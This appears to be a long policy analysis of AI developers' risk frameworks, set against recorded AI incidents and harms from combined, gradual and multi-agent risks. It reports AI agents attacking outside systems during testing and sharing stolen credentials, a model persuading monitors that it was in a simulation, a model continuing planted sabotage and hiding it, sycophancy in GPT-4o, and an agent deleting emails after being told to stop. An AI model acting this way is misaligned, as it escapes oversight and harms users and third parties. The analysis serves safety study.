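OpenAI replies that the public was never exposed to the models as they ran in July. In September, it said that tests it had run since suggested the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. According to OpenAI, the filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as high-risk, and the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company checked. It also said the instructions and software that its products use could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

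This is good evidence that an ordinary customer's agent would not have done the same thing, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would have stopped every agent. OpenAI described some of these experiments as preliminary, and even if only a hundredth of the 700 attackers had remained, there would have been seven. In July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others. The reviewer and the filters would have had to stop the remaining attackers, and they might well have done so.

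Anthropic ran the same kind of check on its three main incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while the classifiers that Anthropic's coding product uses to stop dangerous actions would have blocked two. But some new monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, the incident that worried Anthropic most, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

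So OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of the release decision for the products that decision covers. But it doesn't justify relying on that decision to manage the risk, because the models did the damage during testing, when the safeguards were missing. OpenAI had deliberately removed them to collect the evidence it needs for its release decisions.

OpenAI could have kept some safeguards on while testing its models' hacking ability. It had to turn off filters that refuse hacking requests, because they would ruin the test. But monitoring for attacks on outside systems and properly sealing the network don't affect the score of an agent that keeps to its task. OpenAI now requires both for its riskiest tests, and could have done so before July without learning any less about what its models can do.

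## How much of the harm recorded so far falls outside the lists?

Most recorded cases of harm fall outside the lists. Public records of AI harm consist mostly of scams, faked images, invented legal citations and chatbots that gave dangerous advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no category for any of these on their own lists. This doesn't prove the lists wrong, since developers wrote them for disasters that have not happened yet. But some of the recorded harms followed directly from a decision to release a model or a feature, and in those cases nothing on the developer's list was a reason to hold it back.

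### Who counts AI incidents, and how

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of confirmed harms, alleged harms and near misses. Anyone can submit a case, usually from a news story, and volunteer editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event. The archive held 869 incidents in January 2025, when Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues compared it with what developers disclose about their models for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). By the end of July 2026, its numbering had reached 1,618.

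The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combines 1,725 risks described in 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies those categories to real events. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model labels about 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) lists the ten kinds of harm that the severity ratings cover, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy.

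The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models pick out the events that involve AI harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event that caused actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Because the total includes hazards, it is not a count of harmful events. One of that month's hazards is a speech in which the head of the Australian bank ANZ warned about the risks of AI.

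In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) produced a cleaner figure by merging the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third archive, grouping records of the same event, and screening the OECD's reports for actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Malicious use accounted for 43% of them, and failures and limitations of the AI systems for 13%.

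The same two domains are the largest in the MIT tracker, in the same order. Within malicious use, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the vast majority of cases as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Only 2% of cases arose before deployment, so the 2026 break-ins during testing are an unusual kind of case.

The tracker also sorts incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. It classifies 5% as "unacceptable", the level the Act prohibits, and 26% as "high risk". Roughly seven in ten fall into neither group. These levels depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring or policing. They are separate from the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, so the 26% does not measure how much harm the Code would cover.

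### Comparing the records with the developers' lists

The databases and the developers use different categories, so they can be compared only roughly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026 into ten themes. The last column of the table below gives the nearest category on the three companies' lists.

| Theme | New entries | Nearest category |
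| --- | --- | --- |
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | None |
| Political influence operations | 25 | Manipulation, at Google DeepMind |
| Errors in legal documents, journalism and other formal records | 19 | None |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | None |
| Fake sexual images and sexual abuse | 12 | None |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | None |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 | None |
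| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Cyberattacks or misalignment |
| Policing, civil rights and automated official decisions | 8 | None |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | None |

On this reading, 112 of the 148 entries (76%) have no related category at any of the three companies. Without Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold for manipulation, the share rises to 93%. Counting scams as manipulation, as MIT's classification does, would lower the share from 76% to 57%. But Google DeepMind's threshold involves changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and a faked video of a celebrity selling cryptocurrency is a poor fit.

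Even the entries that match by subject mostly fall far below the developers' thresholds. The group for agents and cybersecurity includes a case in which an AI agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails after she had told it to stop. That is misaligned behaviour, but not severe harm. None of Atherton's ten themes concerns biological weapons or automated AI research.

The percentages describe one batch of entries, and the editors' choices shaped that batch. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political entries are about Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of how often each harm occurs. Many entries also have little to do with frontier developers, such as the one about a Waymo robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, which a better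 list at OpenAI would not have prevented.

Two other studies compare incidents with what companies disclose, though neither uses the safety frameworks. Rao and colleagues looked at model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, and found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation, which account for a large share of recorded incidents.

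Allmendinger and colleagues used the risk disclosures that companies listed on American stock exchanges must file for investors. For 1,901 incidents, they could check the company's filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither time. This was true of 33% of system failures, such as a crash with driver assistance switched on, and 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The overall share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the share for harms to society barely fell.

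Filings exist to warn investors, so they tend to list risks that could cost the company money. Safety frameworks have a different purpose and leave out different harms, but their contents also reflect that purpose. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) describes a more general worry that lists based on theory or regulation may miss the ways deployed systems fail.

### Misuse that Anthropic found on its own service

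Incident databases depend on the press, but a developer can see misuse that no journalist knows about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven areas of harm, and only one clearly corresponds to any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

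| Area of harm | What Anthropic found | Threshold in the scaling policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber operations | Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | None |
| Influence operations | A commercial platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters | None |
| Surveillance | Clients built systems to identify and monitor dissidents | None |
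| Scams and fraud | A network of fake dating apps defrauded users | None |
| Biological misuse | Scientists evaded Anthropic's regional blocks to work on dangerous viruses and toxins | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen developed guidance software for rockets and missiles | None in practice |
| Distillation | People used Claude's outputs to copy its abilities | None |

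Conventional weapons are a partial exception. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions them, but the company does not yet evaluate that field. Its separate compliance framework covers cyberattacks and manipulation, so Anthropic's documents include categories for three of the seven areas.

Several of these cases were serious. The group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group was working on a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In another case, Russian freelancers built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets,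 including people, and order a detonation without human approval.

A working rocket might kill dozens of people, which is well short of what Anthropic means by a catastrophe. The company banned the accounts in the weapons cases under its usage policy, and has since launched classifiers to detect work on explosives and weapons. These steps can limit later misuse, but they can't take away what a group has already learned. By the time of the ban, the Yemeni group had built its own simulation tools that work without Claude.

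The biological cases show that a listed harm can still get past the protections. Anthropic designed its main biological classifier to stop novices from making known weapons. The classifier confined a researcher planning work on bird flu to two of Anthropic's weakest models. But it let through most of the work of two other researchers, who were redesigning toxins for state-supported programmes. Anthropic says this was by design, because the same work can lead to painkillers. It does not accuse the scientists of intending harm. It concludes that such advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

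Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show how common each kind of misuse is. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The report is better evidence about the kinds of harm people attempt than about whether Anthropic was right to release any particular model.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

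On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they seemed to want to hear. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

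OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

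Staff could therefore have stopped the release by acting on the testers' doubts. But staff will usually give more weight to a successful user trial than to a vague sense that something is off, unless a rule requires otherwise. The Preparedness Framework had no such rule. OpenAI had published version 2 ten days earlier, and none of its categories covers a model that agrees too readily with its users.

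OpenAI also reported that some of its other safety tests could block a release, but that these mostly looked for harm by malicious users. It had used its tests for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to stop a launch. Afterwards, the company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative. This was a sensible change, and it amounted to an admission that OpenAI had not previously treated these problems as reasons to block a release.

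### Suicide and delusion

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters.

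Some cases involve delusions. The AI Incident Database records an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a Californian man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025. That was a month before the update that made the model more sycophantic, so if the allegation is true, withdrawing the update could not have solved the whole problem.

Unlike sycophancy, self-harm was already part of OpenAI's pre-release testing. But on the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable over a long conversation. A model can answer a single question about suicide correctly and then fail someone who has confided in it for weeks. Even if self-harm had been a category in the Preparedness Framework, a test built from short exchanges might have missed this failure.

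In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for future models. Emotional reliance means that someone becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other people or their own wellbeing. OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

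That figure does not mean that ChatGPT harmed 1.2 million people. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and some who confide in a chatbot may be better off for it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly. They combined OpenAI's figures with data on how many Americans use each service:

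| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% |

The estimate depends on some large assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. They also took its failure rates from a set of deliberately difficult conversations, so their estimate of the number of bad responses is probably too high. The trend seems more trustworthy. OpenAI's models improved a good deal during 2025, but use grew faster, so the total number of bad responses probably rose.

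OpenAI now reports self-harm results in its system cards, including the one for GPT-6 Astra. It does not publish a minimum score that a model must reach, so outsiders still cannot tell what result would stop a release.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok can edit photographs and post the results on X, the social network under the same ownership. In late December 2025, X made this easier to do, and large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of the images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

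X restricted the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026. Five days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothes. Reports of abuse continued. In a 30 January entry in the AI Incident Database, users reportedly asked Grok to remove the redactions from photographs of women and children in the Epstein files, and it produced images in response. Another entry concerns a man in Pennsylvania who allegedly used Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

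xAI's own rules already prohibited pornographic images of real people and the sexualisation of children. These rules told customers how to behave, but they set no standard that a new feature had to meet before launch. The nearest category in the company's risk framework was malicious use. Stripping a stranger in a photograph is malicious in the ordinary sense, but xAI had written that category with mass-casualty weapons and similar dangers in mind.

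A tester with a dozen photographs could have found the problem in an hour before release. xAI also had a public warning, because in August 2025 a journalist at The Verge found that its video generator would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The restrictions X introduced in January show that it could have limited the feature from the start. Testing whether a model can help with bioweapons is difficult and expensive, but here the developer only needed a rule requiring someone to check for the problem and a willingness to delay the feature.

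### Did the other policies have power over releases?

A defender of short lists would say that these three cases fall under the companies' other policies. None came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and developers can fix this kind of mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in a few days.

The argument about severity is right that a flattering chatbot and an engineered virus should not trigger the same response, and nobody needs to halt a model's development because it praises bad business plans. But the argument doesn't distinguish between the model, which a company can repair, and the harm, which it often can't. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a few days, but no update can reverse a death or retrieve the 3 million images on X that people had already seen and copied.

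The claim that other policies cover these harms is easier to check, because a policy is a real alternative to the list only if it can stop a release. By that standard, the three cases came out differently:

- OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the GPT-4o update, but had no test for its main fault and no rule that gave weight to the testers' doubts.
- OpenAI tested for self-harm, but not in the long conversations where its safeguards were weakest, and it had no standard test for delusion or emotional reliance.
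- xAI prohibited the images but had published no condition that the feature had to meet, and it tightened its safeguards only after the abuse had become a public scandal.

OpenAI's position has since improved. Its May 2025 promise gives staff a reason to block a model over its behaviour, and it now tests for several of the harms it previously missed. But it made the promise in a blog post and set no threshold, whereas its Preparedness Framework specifies who reviews the evidence and what must be in place before release. Outsiders therefore have very few criteria for judging whether OpenAI has kept its promise about personality or emotional reliance.

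A developer could fix this by keeping its list of catastrophic risks short and publishing a second set of release conditions for common harms such as flattery, with milder consequences for failing them. Before launching an image editor, for example, it might have to show that the tool refuses nearly all attempts to undress real people, and fix the tool if it does not. Such a condition might delay a launch by a week or two.

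### What incident counts cannot show

Counting incidents is a poor way to decide which harms deserve a category. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count can rise for at least three reasons: people report more of what happens, more people use AI, or each use becomes more harmful. A count can also be far from the scale of the underlying problem. They estimated that chatbots gave 4 million bad responses about self-harm in the United States in 2025, but they found only 12 relevant entries for that year in the AI Incident Database, six of them about individual people. The OECD monitor returned 77 entries. After removing duplicates and general articles, they were left with three individual cases, which they counted as four harms.

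News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events and stories in English, and tends to miss harms that are private or spread thinly over many people. Successful criminals do not usually disclose which model they used. Allmendinger and colleagues could identify no company behind 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious use, so nobody can say how many involved a frontier model.

New laws will fill only part of this gap. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "critical safety incident" to include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and some kinds of deception by a model. New York has adopted the same definition. A developer would probably not have to report a sycophantic update or a wave of sexualised images, so regulators will learn most about the harms already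 on the lists. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither state requires the reports to be public.

The small overlap between the lists and the records is also unsurprising. Developers' lists exist for events that would be terrible even once, just as a chemical plant has to guard against explosions even though its accident book is full of burns and falls. If the lists and safeguards worked perfectly, the record would contain no catastrophes, and every recorded harm would fall outside the lists.

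The trouble is that the record would look much the same if the world had merely been lucky so far. An earlier example put the highest plausible risk after 40 safe models at about 7% a year, and a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives such a limit for any number of releases. Suppose developers have released 60 models, none has caused a catastrophe, and each release had the same independent probability p of causing one. The chance of getting through all 60 safely is (1 − p)^60. To find the highest value of p that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

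(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/60 = 5%

After n safe releases, the true rate of catastrophe could still be as high as about 3/n. For the 60 releases on record, that limit is about one in 20, or 4.9% when calculated exactly. Developers would need about 3,000 safe releases to bring it down to one in 1,000.

Five per cent is the upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But the calculation treats the releases as independent, which makes the limit too low. Models from one company share training methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the others too. If the 60 releases were equivalent to only 10 independent trials, the limit would rise to about 26%.

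For the listed catastrophes, a developer has to rely mostly on tests and arguments because it has so little experience to draw on. More common harms are easier to observe, since a company with hundreds of millions of users can detect within days a harm that affects one person in 10,000, if it looks for it. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, and it can check whether a model that did well in pre-release tests also does well with real users, but it has no way to do that for bioweapons. OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure, yet it leaves off its list some of the harms that are easiest to measure.

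## Can separate categories capture combined, gradual and multi-agent harms?

Developers assess each risk category separately and usually test one model at a time. This works for a harm such as a nerve gas attack by a novice, which a single ability in a single model could make possible. It works less well when several moderate risks compound one another, when harm builds up over years across many companies, or when agents that behave well alone cause harm as a group.

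### Risks that multiply

GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability increases both dangers that OpenAI planned for, misuse by a malicious user and harm by a misaligned model. A misaligned model can cause harm without an attacker, so the second danger depends on how often people run the model, how often it oversteps its limits and how often it then succeeds.

Suppose people run an agent a million times in a year. In one run in 10,000 it exceeds its authority, for instance by using a password that nobody gave it, and half of those attempts succeed:

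harmful events = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.5 = 50

A capability threshold mostly concerns the last of these numbers, the chance of success. Now suppose the developer releases a better model:

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in a year | 1 million | 20 million |
| Chance of exceeding its authority | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful events | 50 | 180 |

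The new model is ten times better behaved but causes more than three times as many harmful events, mainly because people trust it with more work. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview similarly, as its best-aligned model but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients attempt more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, reject the comparison, arguing that climbers choose their risks, while the public is more like passengers on a plane that AI keeps in the air.

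Most of the 50 events would be minor, but if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being severe, there would be about a 5% chance of at least one severe event that year. Testing might not reveal the behaviour beforehand, since a 1-in-10,000 behaviour has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 test runs.

OpenAI's rule on "large-scale" internal use and Anthropic's misalignment threshold both take scale into account, but neither company gives a number for how much use is too much. Monitoring helps by reducing the total number of events. A monitor that stopped nine in ten of the new model's successful attempts would cut the total from 180 to 18, which is a good reason for OpenAI to monitor Astra's tool use, both inside and outside the company.

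The two dangers can also combine. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. But when the institute started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and usually hid what it was doing. An attacker could create that situation by planting text in a file the model reads. A test of whether the model refuses criminals would miss this, as would a test of whether it misbehaves unprompted.

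Some combinations involve models from more than one company. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed that attackers can combine two individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone. For example, an attacker could ask a strong model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and a weaker, less guarded model for the rest. The strong model's developer could test it thoroughly and still find nothing wrong.

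### Slow changes in who holds power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of people's work at lower cost, each organisation has a reason to replace them, and any that refuses may lose out to its rivals. The organisations then have less reason to care what people want.

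The effects can reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers can spend their profits on influencing laws, and a state that collects most of its taxes from such companies depends less on its citizens. Each step may look like an improvement, such as faster benefits decisions or cheaper legal help. By the time people object, they may have too little influence left to reverse the change.

The main question is whether people's legal rights would survive the loss of their economic leverage. Voters could still tax AI companies or reserve some jobs for people, and good AI advisers could help them see what they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the same pressures would affect the governments and media that people would use to resist. This mechanism seems plausible to me, but the paper's argument is theoretical, and nobody knows how fast or how far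 the process would go.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where AI helps a few people seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders could remove this check by staffing an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey only them. A developer's executives could also build secret loyalties into models that others then rely on, or a small group could keep the best planning and hacking systems to itself.

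Anthropic's category for automated research and development covers some of these harms. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that very rapid technical progress could change power structures within and between nations, for example if an authoritarian regime gained a growing lead in AI. It thought the value at stake could be several times that in any of its other threat models, though it had not agreed on an estimate of the probability.

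The category also addresses abuse by a developer's own leaders. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models cross the threshold show that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not promise to follow this industry-wide recommendation on its own, but it does plan to log all its critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff.

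The trigger is a problem because Anthropic set this threshold so high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's February argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. Power could also shift without much automated research. A model that can run a tax office or censor a newspaper may be far from replacing a top scientist, so a country could hand over much of its administration to AI while every model stayed below the threshold.

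Anthropic also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low in its August report. It argued that such a flaw would be hard to hide and that few people would have a motive, since causing a catastrophe would not be in their interest. The argument about motive works for someone who would die in the catastrophe too, but it is much weaker for someone who wants to build a secretly loyal model and use it to rule a country.

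Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's framework has a category for concentration of power. A loss of self-government without bloodshed, such as through a manipulated election, would not by itself meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Developers can reasonably object to adding a category for gradual disempowerment because no single release causes it. If OpenAI had held Astra back for a year, companies would have kept automating their work with other models. No test score marks the point at which releasing one more model would leave people with too little influence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats the balance of power between state and society as a matter for public policy, alongside taxation and geopolitics.

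The objection is much weaker for coups. A secret loyalty is a property of a particular model, and a developer can look for it before release. Withholding a model can even increase the danger, because the company keeps the advantage of its best system to itself. According to thezvi, Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. There may be good safety reasons not to release Model 2, but someone planning to seize power would also want secrecy and exclusive access. A category whose only remedy is to delay release could therefore increase the risk of a coup.

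### Groups that behave worse than their members

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI agent with a team made from the same model. In one task, they asked the agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect program would have needed about $1,445 per patient to catch 95% of cases. The agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

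The team had eight coders and a project manager that divided the work. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

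The main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

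The most dependable remedy was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. With both measures, the sepsis teams did about as well as a single agent. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help.

Teams also did worse than single agents on a second task, building a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. But this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less clearly. The study is also limited because it used only Claude models and treated a single agent's compromise between safety and cost as the right standard. A team that chose a cheaper program had not disobeyed anyone, but the instructions described a missed case of sepsis as fatal, and a team that fails to check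 for missed cases has not made a considered compromise.

In that study, all the agents worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each person their own agent and made the agents share something scarce. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, and compared each team with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other:

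| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A computing budget for researchers | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the asker's agent had almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the order before the message arrived. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support.

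Larger teams could also be passive. With the shared budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Most of these failures, such as a late dinner, are inconvenient and far less severe than the harms on the lists. But some would be serious in a hospital, and the agents did not need bad goals to produce them. This makes them hard to place in Anthropic's misalignment category. The threshold in its policy includes inadvertent sabotage, but thezvi points out that the scenario in the August report focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes and careless code.

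### Could a test before release have found this?

Testing a single agent could not have predicted the team results. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so even testing a team on one task was a poor way to predict results on another.

A more basic problem is that groups of AI agents can produce different results even when the models make each choice at nearly the same rate overall. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services. The researchers gave each agent a number, using the same set of numbers and prompts in two conditions. In one condition, everyone in a group received the same number, and in the other, they received different ones. OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini chose each service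 at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

For example, nine agents that each choose service A half the time will usually split between two services if they decide separately, but will all crowd into one if they react to the same signal. Anyone testing the agents one at a time would record 50% in both cases.

Copies of one model are especially likely to act alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their project the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for space in a job queue sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents selling goods matched each other's prices to the penny even after the researchers removed their private channel. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports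 similar uniformity in a traffic experiment and recommends testing whole populations of agents.

Groups of agents can also be more capable than their members, which affects risks already on the lists. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws together, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, though they used about a quarter as much text and searched a narrower area. In the area both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient but found mostly different flaws. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents in the Hugging Face break-in used exploits that others had posted on their message board. A developer that measured only what one agent could do would have underestimated what these agents could do together.

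Developers can test teams of agents before release. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running all their team arrangements once on 74 of their scenarios takes about 5.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and 370 hours if done one after another. That is expensive for a university but a small expense for a frontier developer that already spends heavily on training, so cost is not a good excuse for skipping these tests. However, a developer cannot reproduce every mixture of its own agents with other companies' agents, working for strangers on software that does not exist yet.

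### What a new category could fix

A category helps when a developer can test its own model for the danger and change the model or product in response. Secret loyalties meet this condition, and so does the behaviour of teams of AI agents that the developer sells or uses itself. The developer could require a team to do about as well as a single agent on a set of safety tasks before release. It could also require that one agent in each team be in charge of safety by default. It could add both requirements to an existing misalignment category.

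To assess the total number of harmful events, a company has to look at all its models over a period of time, because use keeps growing after the release decision. Anthropic's Risk Reports already do this every three to six months for the listed threats, but agents could become ten times as common between two reports. A company would respond faster if it set a limit on the expected number of serious incidents and did a new review whenever use doubled.

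When agents from different companies interact, much of the responsibility has to lie with whoever runs the platform they share. One of the best remedies in *Worse Together* was a rule in the ordering software that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with this rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without it. A model developer usually has no control over such software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, accordingly starts from the deployment of agents across organisational boundaries.

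Gradual disempowerment needs to be assessed across a country or the whole industry. Anthropic moves toward this by estimating how high each risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. But that is a thought experiment about other AI companies, and it doesn't measure how many decisions courts, banks and ministries have already handed over to AI. Developers could supply data on how institutions use their models, but a legislature would have to determine which decisions people must keep making themselves.

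## When a risk is on the list, how reliable are the findings?

Developers' tests are fairly good at showing that a model is dangerous and much worse at showing that it is safe. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has the ability to do so. If a model fails to break in, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it too little time, or it may have held back. Yet companies usually justify a release by concluding that a model is below a threshold or that the remaining risk is low, and both conclusions depend heavily on what the model failed to do in testing.

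### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench hacking challenge on every attempt, so a stronger model could only match its score. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that Mythos Preview saturates many of the company's objective tests and that the company's judgements rest increasingly on subjective evidence.

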